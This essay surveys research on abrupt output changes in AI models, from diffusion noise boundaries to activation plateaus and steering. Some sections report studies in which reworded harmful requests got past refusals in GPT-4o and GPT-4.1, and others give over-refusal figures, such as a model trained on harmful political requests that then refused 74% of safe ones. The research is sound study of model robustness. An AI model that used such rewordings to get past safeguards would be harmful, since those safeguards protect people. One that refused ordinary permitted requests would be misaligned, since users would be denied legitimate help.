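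Rounding may also be a cause, although this is an inference from how computers store numbers, not a published finding. Half-precision numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart. The figure of 10⁻⁸ is close to the smallest positive number the format can hold, not its precision for numbers of ordinary size, which make up most of a starting noise. If the program stores the noise in half precision, a step of 0.00001 leaves most of its numbers unchanged and moves a few by a whole rounding step.

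Near a boundary, these irregular errors could determine whether the picture shows a lion or a mountain. Lions and mountains would then be mixed in a band around a simple boundary, and magnifying the band would reveal more mixture. This resembles what Lobashev and colleagues saw. The network's calculations add further rounding errors, which the run can enlarge. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a limit on this amplification. The limit rises as the kinds of data become narrower or farther apart.

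The limited number of steps could also contribute, though this is again an inference. A sampler approximates the smooth flow with 50 straight moves. If a move is too long, one run can jump past another, which cannot happen under the exact flow in one dimension. Each such crossing can create extra boundary points. Newton's method for solving equations produces fractal boundaries through repeated jumps like these.

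Both explanations are easy to test by generating the same strip of pictures again, once with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and once with several hundred steps. If the mixture shrinks to a clean line with the more precise numbers, rounding caused it. If it does so with more steps, the step size did. Until someone runs these tests, the experiment is good evidence for a very sharp boundary but weak evidence for a fractal one.

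### When the boundaries form

*Caffarelli Regularity and Hierarchical Phase Boundaries in Diffusion Model Latent Space* (Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same researchers, follows the boundaries through the denoising process. At each step, they took the model's estimate of the finished picture and measured how quickly its CLIP vector changed across the square. At first the vector hardly changed anywhere. Then narrow ridges of high sensitivity appeared and branched, forming coarse divisions first and finer ones inside them later. Some pairs of starting points only 0.01 apart led to similar estimates until a ridge separated them.

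They attribute the boundaries to the data, not to the network's design. Their proof treats denoising as a series of maps that each move probability as efficiently as possible, and such a map can jump when its target has gaps. Gaussian noise fills every gap, however, so a true jump could form only in the last step, when the noise disappears. The ridges at earlier steps must be steep but continuous changes.

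The starting noise may give some warning of an abrupt change. *Latent Structure Emergence in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a classifier could predict a picture's class from the starting noise, more reliably for starts with a high confidence score. A low score might therefore mean that a start is near a boundary, but it could also mean that the scoring model has learned that region poorly. The direction of a change matters as well as its size. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) describes large sets of starting noises that all lead to the same content, so a small move out of such a set may change the subject even though a larger move within it changes little.

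### What fresh noise changes

Lobashev and colleagues repeated their analysis with a sampler that adds a little random noise at each step, and the sharp boundaries in the CLIP-based surface disappeared. With this sampler, the same starting point can lead to different pictures on different runs, so the chance of a lion changes gradually across the old boundary. Any single run can still end as either a lion or a mountain.

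The noise that a sampler injects during generation can matter more than the starting noise. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) generated faces in 250 steps and recorded all the injected noise. They compared pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated pictures. When two runs shared the same injected noise, their average similarity was 0.93 with the same starting noise and 0.89 with different starting noises. Without shared injected noise, the average was 0.02.

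Two completely different starting points can end in nearly the same face. In the experiment, two such runs became almost identical within about 20 steps. A likely reason is that early denoising pulls all runs toward the center and erases most of their initial differences, while the shared noise pushes them in the same directions.

The choice of face then depends mainly on the injected noise. Emmerling and colleagues replaced one fifth of the noise sequence at a time and found that replacing the first or last fifth mattered least, which fits the evidence that the middle of a run determines the picture. Replacing a fifth of the sequence is a large change, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tiny one can switch the face. The main experiments also used only faces, and the starting noise might have more influence in a model that draws both lions and mountains.

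### The space around memorized pictures

A different way to study sensitivity is to begin with a finished picture and measure how much noise it can withstand. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, added noise to pictures and found the highest level from which denoising still recovered each one. The distance R between the picture and its noisy version served as the radius of its basin. For a picture made of N numbers, they then calculated the volume of a ball of that radius:

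V = π^(N/2) R^N / Γ(N/2 + 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

Researchers trained models on collections of digits, clothing, small photographs and churches, using anywhere from two pictures to the full collection. Some generated pictures were copies of training pictures. Others, called spurious, appeared repeatedly but were not in the training data, such as a shirt with one sleeve. The rest were new and appeared only once. In all four collections, memorized pictures had the largest basins on average, followed by spurious ones, while new pictures had much smaller basins.

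Comparing volumes makes modest differences in radius look enormous. A small color photograph in CIFAR-10 contains 3,072 numbers, so increasing the ball's radius by 1% makes its volume about 19 trillion times larger. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, also caution that the ball only approximates the real basin, which may extend farther in some directions than in others.

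Few runs from pure noise may reach a picture even when the basin around it is large. Verma and colleagues found that basins form around training pictures before the model starts to produce copies of them. In one model trained on small faces, about 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies. After 500 rounds of adding some noise and removing it again, the share exceeded 30%.

They also proved that a model that has memorized its data exactly will, with high probability, return to a training picture if the starting point is closer to it than a quarter of the distance to the nearest other training picture, and the added noise is small compared with that separation. In trained models, some runs instead settled on pictures that matched no single training example, so stability alone does not prove copying. But a tester who only generates pictures from pure noise could miss training pictures that the model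 reliably reproduces once a run comes close to them.

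## Small rewordings that change an answer or a refusal

The smallest possible change to a prompt is one character, whereas an image model's starting noise can change by as little as the number format allows. Users make small changes to prompts all the time by adding a space, mistyping a word or choosing a synonym, and they usually expect the same answer or refusal as before.

It is difficult to measure whether a small rewording changes a model's answer or refusal. The outcome may seem to change because a scoring program misread the answer, the model picks its tokens at random, or the new wording means something slightly different.

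### Spaces, separators and typos

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats, differing only in details such as separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. They tried 10 formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, in LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models and when the prompt included more worked examples.

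The choice of format could also reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, it lost by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In a later experiment covering 20 models and 39 tasks, reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrases also change the ranking of models.

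More recent models still lose accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. For each group of changes, the table shows the accuracy lost under the most damaging one, in percentage points averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
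|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning here, so it may do better in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer mistakes overall when it reasoned step by step, but changes to words still lowered its score by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without that reasoning.

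Accuracy fell fairly steadily as Romanou and colleagues added more typos to each prompt, but individual answers may still have changed abruptly. Each multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, and the average over thousands of questions can decline smoothly if different answers switch at different numbers of typos.

### Misread answers

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring method. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, and Sclar and colleagues used a version of it. This method can mark an answer wrong even when the model would have given the right answer in a different form if allowed to write freely.

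Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers with the usual methods and also by asking another language model whether each answer matched the correct one. For Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions, scoring with a language model reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across templates from 0.28 to 0.005. It also made the ranking of four open models much more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

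*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) shows how a scoring program can produce a large swing in measured accuracy. One of the five formats tested asked for the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The model Phi-4 usually put its JSON inside the marks that set off a block of code, and the program could read only 2.8% of its answers, so its measured accuracy was 0.7%. Averaged over seven tests, the gap between Phi-4's best and worst formats was 76 points. The gap was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, which nearly always gave answers the program could read.

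In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a misleading hint in the prompt reduced measured accuracy from 38.5% to zero, although all 800 answers were correct. Many answers ended with a citation marker that the scoring program treated as part of the answer, and the hint changed how often the model added the marker.

These are real changes in output, and they matter to any software that has to process it. They are not changes of answer, though.

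Hua and colleagues' own data show that the scoring method doesn't explain everything. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. It was 14% even on the school science questions, where Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions canceled losses on others.

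The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain these changes, although rounding might explain a few. Individual answers therefore depend on the template, but the most extreme swings in average accuracy come more from scoring than from the models.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

To count changes in individual outcomes, researchers use the *flip rate*. They run each prompt in its original and its changed form, record the two outcomes and calculate the share of prompts for which the outcomes differ:

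flip rate = (number of prompts with different outcomes) / (number of prompts)

A model that samples its tokens at random will produce some flips even if nobody changes the prompt. Suppose it refuses a request 90% of the time. Two independent runs disagree if the first refuses and the second complies, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. The flip rate is therefore 18% with no rewording at all. In general, for a refusal probability p, it is

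2p(1 − p)

If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, two runs of the same prompt will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the resampling baseline. If a rewording changes the refusal probability to q, the expected flip rate between the two versions is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). A drop in refusals from 90% to 80% gives a flip rate of 26%, only 8 points above the baseline. If p is 50%, the flip rate is 50% whatever q is, even if the rewording makes the model refuse every time. Running both versions many times and comparing their refusal rates avoids this problem.

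The baseline also depends on the number of runs. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, five runs of that prompt have a 41% chance of including both a refusal and an answer.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's response to a harmful request changes when the identical wording is run again. Larsen gave each of four open models 876 harmful requests and ran every request five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the five labels at a given temperature were not all the same.

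| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, so the first row should contain only zeros. Larsen attributes the remaining flips to rounding and inconsistent labels.

The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed for 89% of the requests for copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. One would expect this if the copyright requests were near a decision boundary and the self-harm requests were far from it.

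Larger commercial models can also give inconsistent responses. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudoscientific statement. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 in a later test, even though the settings were meant to make its output deterministic. At a 30% refusal rate, 42% of pairs of runs would contain one refusal and one answer.

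Resampling shows whether wording matters at all, but testing whether one particular word matters more than others requires a different baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which flipped 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence flipped 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the first result does not by itself show gender bias. The same comparison revealed a gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the method can detect a real effect.

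Yang and colleagues also point out that the flip rate misses changes that leave the most likely answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. They therefore recommend comparing the probabilities where they are available.

### Refusals of reworded requests

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested refusals in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models. Heverin started with about 65 harmful requests that each model had refused, sent 25 reworded versions of each, 3,274 in total, and sorted the responses by hand. A response counted as *partial compliance* if the model declined but still gave meaningful information about what was requested.

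| Outcome | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Partial compliance | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Full compliance | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Flip rate, ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Flip rate, keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Flip rate, malware code | 0% | 0% |

The flip rates here include both partial and full compliance. Ransomware text means material such as a ransom note, and a keylogger is a program that secretly records what someone types. The kind of material requested affected the outcome much more than the style of rewording did.

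About 28% of the requests to GPT-4o and 32% of those to GPT-4.1 had at least one flip. The GPT-4o requests that had any flips averaged about 4 in 25 versions. If flips had been equally likely in every GPT-4o request, about two-thirds of the requests would have had at least one.

Heverin did not rerun the unchanged requests, so the experiment can't show how many of these flips came from rewording. A request that the model refuses only 84% of the time would also produce about 4 flips in 25 identical runs, and the model would usually refuse it in an initial check. Some versions also changed what the request asked for. The figures are good evidence that refusals vary around certain requests, but weak evidence that small wording changes cause the variation.

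Evidence on newer models is thinner. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave models 300 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, in three wordings each. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated all three wordings the same way for 87% to 89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 for 75%. Gondil reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and interprets this as a sharp transition between complying and refusing. But with three wordings, the only possible refusal rates are 0, 33%, 67% and 100%, so that range would be almost empty even if the transition were gradual.

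Developers often put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The user never sees this text, but it can have a larger effect than the user's own wording. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried four alternative system prompts on 36 questions about protein design. Refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points for three models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, but by at most 6.7 points for two Claude models. Weidener and colleagues suspect that Claude's refusals come partly from the system around the model, which would make them less dependent on the prompt.

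*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused the same question in all 15 runs through its website and in none through the developer interface. One possible explanation is that the two use different hidden instructions.

Some rewordings have no measurable effect on average. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined whether models in short scenarios act first to protect a living thing. One model rewrote the scenarios, and two others rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning. In the remaining 262 scenarios, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in behavior. Flips in opposite directions could still cancel out in the average, as with Gemma-2's science answers.

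Strict checks like these matter because a rewording can accidentally drop something important. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied how models respond when a user objects to a correct answer, using several versions of each objection that were meant to be equivalent. Models abandoned their answer 0.9% of the time with one version, but seemed to do so 25% to 30% of the time with three others, which left out an explicit request to reconsider. In addition, many of the apparent changes of mind were objections to the user's premise, such as a model replying that it has no friends after the user mentioned what its friends think.

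### When one word should change the outcome

An abrupt change in a model's behavior is a fault only if it happens between prompts that should get the same response. "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are unsafe to eat?" need opposite answers, so a model that ignored every one-word change would be useless. Likewise, a model should help someone get back into their own email account but not into their neighbor's. The two requests are almost identical as text, so the probability of a refusal has to change steeply between them.

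*RefusalBench* tests whether models switch from answering to refusing at the right point. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, and each group describes the same kind of protein-design task for a harmless, a borderline and a potentially dangerous target. Across 19 models, the overall refusal rate ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but this rate alone is a poor measure of safety because a model can raise it by refusing harmless tasks.

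Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's J, the refusal rate on dangerous requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses only the dangerous requests scores 1, and one that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models also gave hedged but substantial help with some of the dangerous tasks, which a simple count of refusals misses.

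Developers can try to move the boundary between answering and refusing by training on pairs of similar requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on such pairs. They wanted it to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics.

Training only on harmful requests made the model too cautious. In one version, refusals rose from 9.5% to 84.8% on harmful political requests, but also from 2% to 74% on a standard set of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous.

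To correct this, the researchers generated a harmless counterpart on the same subject for each harmful training request, and added about 5,000 of these counterparts to the training data. The two kinds of example had different training goals:

- For a harmful request, training raised the probability of each token in a sample refusal.
- For a harmless request, training kept the probabilities of the next token close to those of the original model. The penalty for moving away from them was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the new model's, and the sum runs over all tokens.

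The harmless examples thus limit how far refusals spread to similar requests. López-Ávila and colleagues tested the result on 1,539 new pairs.

| Refusal rate | Without harmless counterparts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| Harmless requests | 32.9% | 4.2% |

On these pairs, the model wrongly refused about 440 fewer harmless requests but answered about 64 more harmful ones. Youden's J, calculated from the rates of these two errors, rose from 0.59 to 0.84. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 64 answers could do, and it might not be for a subject more dangerous than political persuasion.

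The experiment covered one topic and mainly one model. It measured refusal rates on each side of the boundary, so a model could still refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another.

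## Flat regions and steep boundaries inside a language model

A prompt can change only by whole characters, so rewording experiments can't show what happens between two wordings. An experimenter can, however, take the model's internal vectors, called activations, for two prompts and move from one set to the other in very small steps. The output often hardly changes for much of the way and then changes a great deal within a short stretch.

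In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from real text in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors instead, the predictions changed immediately. They called the region around a real activation where predictions barely change an *activation plateau*.

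### Mixing the activations of two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, developed this observation into a picture of large regions with sharp borders. One of their examples compares the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same words ending in "in" instead of "very". The method has four steps:

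1. Run both prompts and record the residual stream at the last token after the first layer. Call the two vectors A and B.
2. Run the first prompt again, but replace its vector with the mixture A + α(B − A), which equals A when α = 0 and B when α = 1.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure how far the final vector is from the one the unchanged first prompt produces.
4. Repeat this for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1, and divide each distance by the distance at α = 1.

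If F stands for the remaining layers, the distance in step 3 is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the most likely next word was "quiet" after the first prompt and "a" after the second. As α increased, the distance stayed nearly constant, jumped near the middle and then leveled off. The gap between the logits of the two words followed a similar curve, so the jump changed the model's prediction and not just its internal values.

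When two prompts had similar meanings, such as a sentence about a dusty book ending in a cloud of "mist" or a cloud of "dust", the distance instead grew in nearly a straight line. Janiak and colleagues interpret this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models make finer distinctions.

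They then sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and tested five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In both model families, Qwen2 and OLMo, the typical jump was steeper in larger models. It also became steeper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Training may sharpen existing boundaries or create more of them, and maps of OLMo-7B at different stages of training show signs of both.

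Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Later experiments that rotated activations instead of mixing them in a straight line did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the method or the version of the model.

### How gentle layers build a steep boundary

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the jump in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They recorded the result after each layer and found that the flat parts became flatter and the boundary steeper as the activations passed through the model. The steepness depended most on the number of layers between the change and the measurement, although early layers sharpened the boundary more than late ones.

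Besides attention, each layer has a feedforward block, which processes each token's vector separately. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the feedforward outputs constant while mixing the activations, the plateaus disappeared completely. Holding the attention outputs constant instead made little difference. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without its normalization steps, which rescale the vectors. At the boundary, the feedforward blocks became much more sensitive to small changes in their input.

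Error correction would explain why a model learns flat regions separated by steep boundaries. Researchers widely believe that language models use *superposition*, meaning that they represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. The directions for different concepts, often called features, then have to overlap slightly, so each active feature also produces weak signals for others. To calculate reliably, the model has to remove these weak signals and preserve the strong ones.

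A simple rule shows how this produces both a flat region and a steep edge. Let x be the strength of a feature, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and suppose every layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. Each layer then moves values below 0.5 toward 0 and values above 0.5 toward 1.

| Starting strength | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
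| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.829 | 1.000 |

Starting at 0.05 or at 0.25 makes no difference after ten layers, but 0.45 and 0.55 end at opposite extremes. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 for one layer and about 58 for ten. The rule can pull values together at both ends only by spreading them apart in the middle, so correcting small errors makes the model more sensitive to errors near the threshold.

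### Does the correction favor particular features?

Plateaus alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because a model might resist all small perturbations without treating features specially. Heimersheim and Mendel tried to test this by comparing random directions with directions toward other real activations, and found that the model responded to smaller perturbations toward real activations. But Lee (2024) showed that the comparison was flawed, because both kinds of direction involved subtracting the original activation. Heimersheim has since said that this may explain much of the difference.

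Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a stronger test. If a model corrects errors feature by feature, a perturbation along one feature should pass the threshold sooner than an equally large one divided between two features. They turned an activation vector a through an angle α toward a direction d:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u

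Here u is the part of d at right angles to a, scaled to length 1. The formula keeps the vector's length constant, so any effect comes from the change of direction. In the main experiment, they rotated the vector after an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The *plateau-breaking angle* was the smallest angle at which the effect passed a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest effect of the less influential direction.

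They repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions and fitted the results with

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the separate directions, α is the plateau-breaking angle for their mixture, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture. If the exponent p is 2, only the overall size of the perturbation matters, after allowing for each direction's sensitivity. If p is larger, mixtures have to go further than pure directions to break the plateau. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a perturbation 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large, measured by the sine of the angle.

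They compared three kinds of candidate feature with three controls:

- *Contrastive* directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered concepts such as gender and wealth, as well as natural and programming languages.
- *Sparse autoencoder* directions come from a separate network that breaks activations into a small number of parts.
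- *MELBO* directions come from a search for the perturbations that most affect later layers.
- *Principal component* directions, the first control, are those along which ordinary activations vary most.
- *Random-difference* directions average the differences between randomly paired activations. They resemble contrastive directions but have no shared concept.
- *Random* directions are equally likely to point anywhere.

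The last column of the table applies the formula for an even mixture to each average exponent.

| Kind of direction | Average p (95% interval) | Extra perturbation for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Principal component | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
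| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The candidate features differ from the controls by only a few percent in the size of perturbation needed. The evidence is strongest for the contrastive directions. Their average exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, threshold, text source and effect measure, and when they tried five other models. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2 as they turned contrastive directions toward random ones.

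The effect might be small partly because the candidate directions were inaccurate. In an artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions moderately misaligned with them. That network has just two layers, so these values may not apply to language models.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider other explanations for plateaus, such as a general robustness learned in training, or a mechanism that returns activations to the region they occupy on ordinary text. A direction with a high exponent is not necessarily a feature. When they searched for such directions, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

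### Steering from one region to another

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations around circles and measured how quickly the output of a block of layers changed. They treated slow stretches, where nearby activations draw together, as basins. They found a fast stretch, which acts as a barrier, between two activations from real text. Artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared one basin with no barrier between them. Barrier height alone separated real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly in three models.

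They also looked along the direction linked to refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Many tokens in an ordinary answer had a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. When they pushed only the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into that basin, the model refused to answer, and later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin without further pushes. The refusal basin therefore existed before they steered the model, and the push only moved the activation across a boundary.

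Experiments that vary the strength of a steering vector often report a tipping point. *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-2 Small a choice between a reassuring answer and an unsupportive one, and tried many strengths of a vector for reassurance. The preferred answer switched at a strength close to zero, but the difference between the two logits rose steadily through that point. The two answers were nearly tied without steering, so a small amount of steering changed which one the model preferred. Random vectors had little effect.

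*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) also derives a smooth curve, for a simplified model. Adding a steering vector v with strength s changes the model's logits from Wh to W(h + sv), where h is the internal vector and W is the matrix that turns it into logits. The gap between any two logits therefore changes linearly with s, and the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. Most individual tokens become more likely at first and then less likely, with unrelated tokens peaking before those of the target concept. The simplified model has no layers after the steering, so it can't produce the plateaus that later layers create. Tests on eleven language models nevertheless supported its predictions.

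Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined steering with examples in the prompt. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct yes-or-no questions about its personality, after up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona such as a psychopath. For N examples and steering strength m, they modeled the logarithm of the odds of an answer in that persona as

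am + b + γNᵏ

where a, b, γ and k are fitted numbers. The persona becomes the more likely outcome when this expression reaches zero, at

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/k)

With the illustrative values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the switch comes at 36 examples without steering. A steering strength of 1 reduces this to 16, and a strength of 2 reduces it to 4.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behavior on data left out of the fit. Bigelow and colleagues describe the two outcomes as phases and warn that behavior can change suddenly at the border between them. But the formula is smooth. With the numbers above and no steering, the chance of a persona answer rises from 10% to 90% between about 14 and 67 examples. Only greedy decoding would turn this gradual rise into a jump, at 36 examples. However, the formula was fitted to averages over many prompts, which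 can hide abrupt switches in individual prompts, as with typos in test questions.

### The claim of a cusp in GPT-2

A post on an online forum makes the bolder claim that GPT-2 crosses a fold when interpreting an ambiguous period. After "The temperature was 98.", the next token could continue a decimal or start a new sentence. The author added a vector after an early layer to favor a new sentence. The probability of a digit was 0.878 at strength 20, almost the same as without steering, but 0.001 at strength 30. The gap between the leading logits also changed much faster in this range, so the softmax alone did not cause the drop.

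The required strength varied between prompts. The author took this as evidence of a *cusp*, a point where two folds meet. Near a cusp, one parameter determines whether changing another causes a gradual shift or a jump. Here the first parameter was the steering strength and the second was the context. The author also found that pushing a sentence ending toward a decimal took about four times as much strength as pushing a decimal toward a sentence ending.

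These results fit a fixed boundary equally well. The vector enters once, so it changes the state from which the later layers start but not the layers themselves, which makes this a boundary crossing rather than a bifurcation. Different prompts can start at different distances from the same boundary, which would also explain why one direction takes more strength than the other.

Hysteresis, the delayed switch back that a fold produces, can't happen here because every run starts afresh. The same prompt and strength give the same probabilities whether the experimenter has been raising or lowering the strength.

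An experimenter could test for a bifurcation by adding the steering vector at every layer, so that it changes the rule at each step, and comparing where many starting states settle. Steering can also act as a parameter when a model's output becomes its next input, as in Jones's feedback experiments.

### Distance to a boundary as a warning

After the last layer, the distance to the boundary between two tokens is easy to calculate, because this boundary is a flat surface, as *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) shows. If the logit of token t is the inner product of a fixed vector eₜ and the final vector, the distance from the final vector to the boundary with its closest rival r is

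distance = margin / ‖eₜ − eᵣ‖

The same margin can therefore mean different distances for different pairs of tokens.

An activation can end far from a boundary even if it was close to one in an earlier layer. Under the simple rule for error correction, strengths of 0.45 and 0.55 end at opposite extremes, although they start only 0.1 apart. The slope is also a poor warning sign on a plateau, because it stays near zero until the activation is close to the edge. A tester would have to measure the distance to the boundary in an early layer and know which direction to search.

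Simple measurements have a mixed record at predicting the effects of steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined 50 behaviors and found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, across 24 groups of concepts, steering tended to be stronger when a concept lined up more closely with the model's output step. Measuring this match helps to choose a layer, but it does not give the distance from a particular activation to a boundary.

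Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, using the position of the next basin to set the strength for each token. On web text, 6.6% of tokens still came out in a language other than Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. The improvement on Wikipedia text was smaller, from 11.2% to 10.6%. The basins therefore contain some information about individual activations, but using it required a search along a known direction for every token.

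It is also unclear how often ordinary prompts come near these boundaries. A mixture of two activations may be a vector that no text would produce. The test with 1,000 unrelated pairs put the last vector of one prompt into the context of another, so even the endpoint was artificial. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder directions and found weaker plateaus around them than around real ones. Results from artificial activations may therefore misrepresent how the model handles real text.

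Ordinary inputs show some boundary effects. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compared the activations for different numbers in six models. The distances between activations fit a scale with an extra gap where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100, better than a purely gradual scale. But this finding is about the spacing of activations, not sudden changes in output, and numbers with different digit counts also look different as text.

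A direct test would measure how far the early activations of many ordinary prompts are from a boundary, then reword each prompt slightly and check whether the model's answers change most often for the prompts closest to a boundary.

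## Rounding errors that change the output

Under greedy decoding, a language model should produce the same text every time it receives the same prompt. But the text often changes when the model runs on a different kind of chip or processes a different number of other prompts at the same time. These changes come from rounding errors, which usually affect the model's calculations far less than changing a word in the prompt would.

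### Why the order of addition matters

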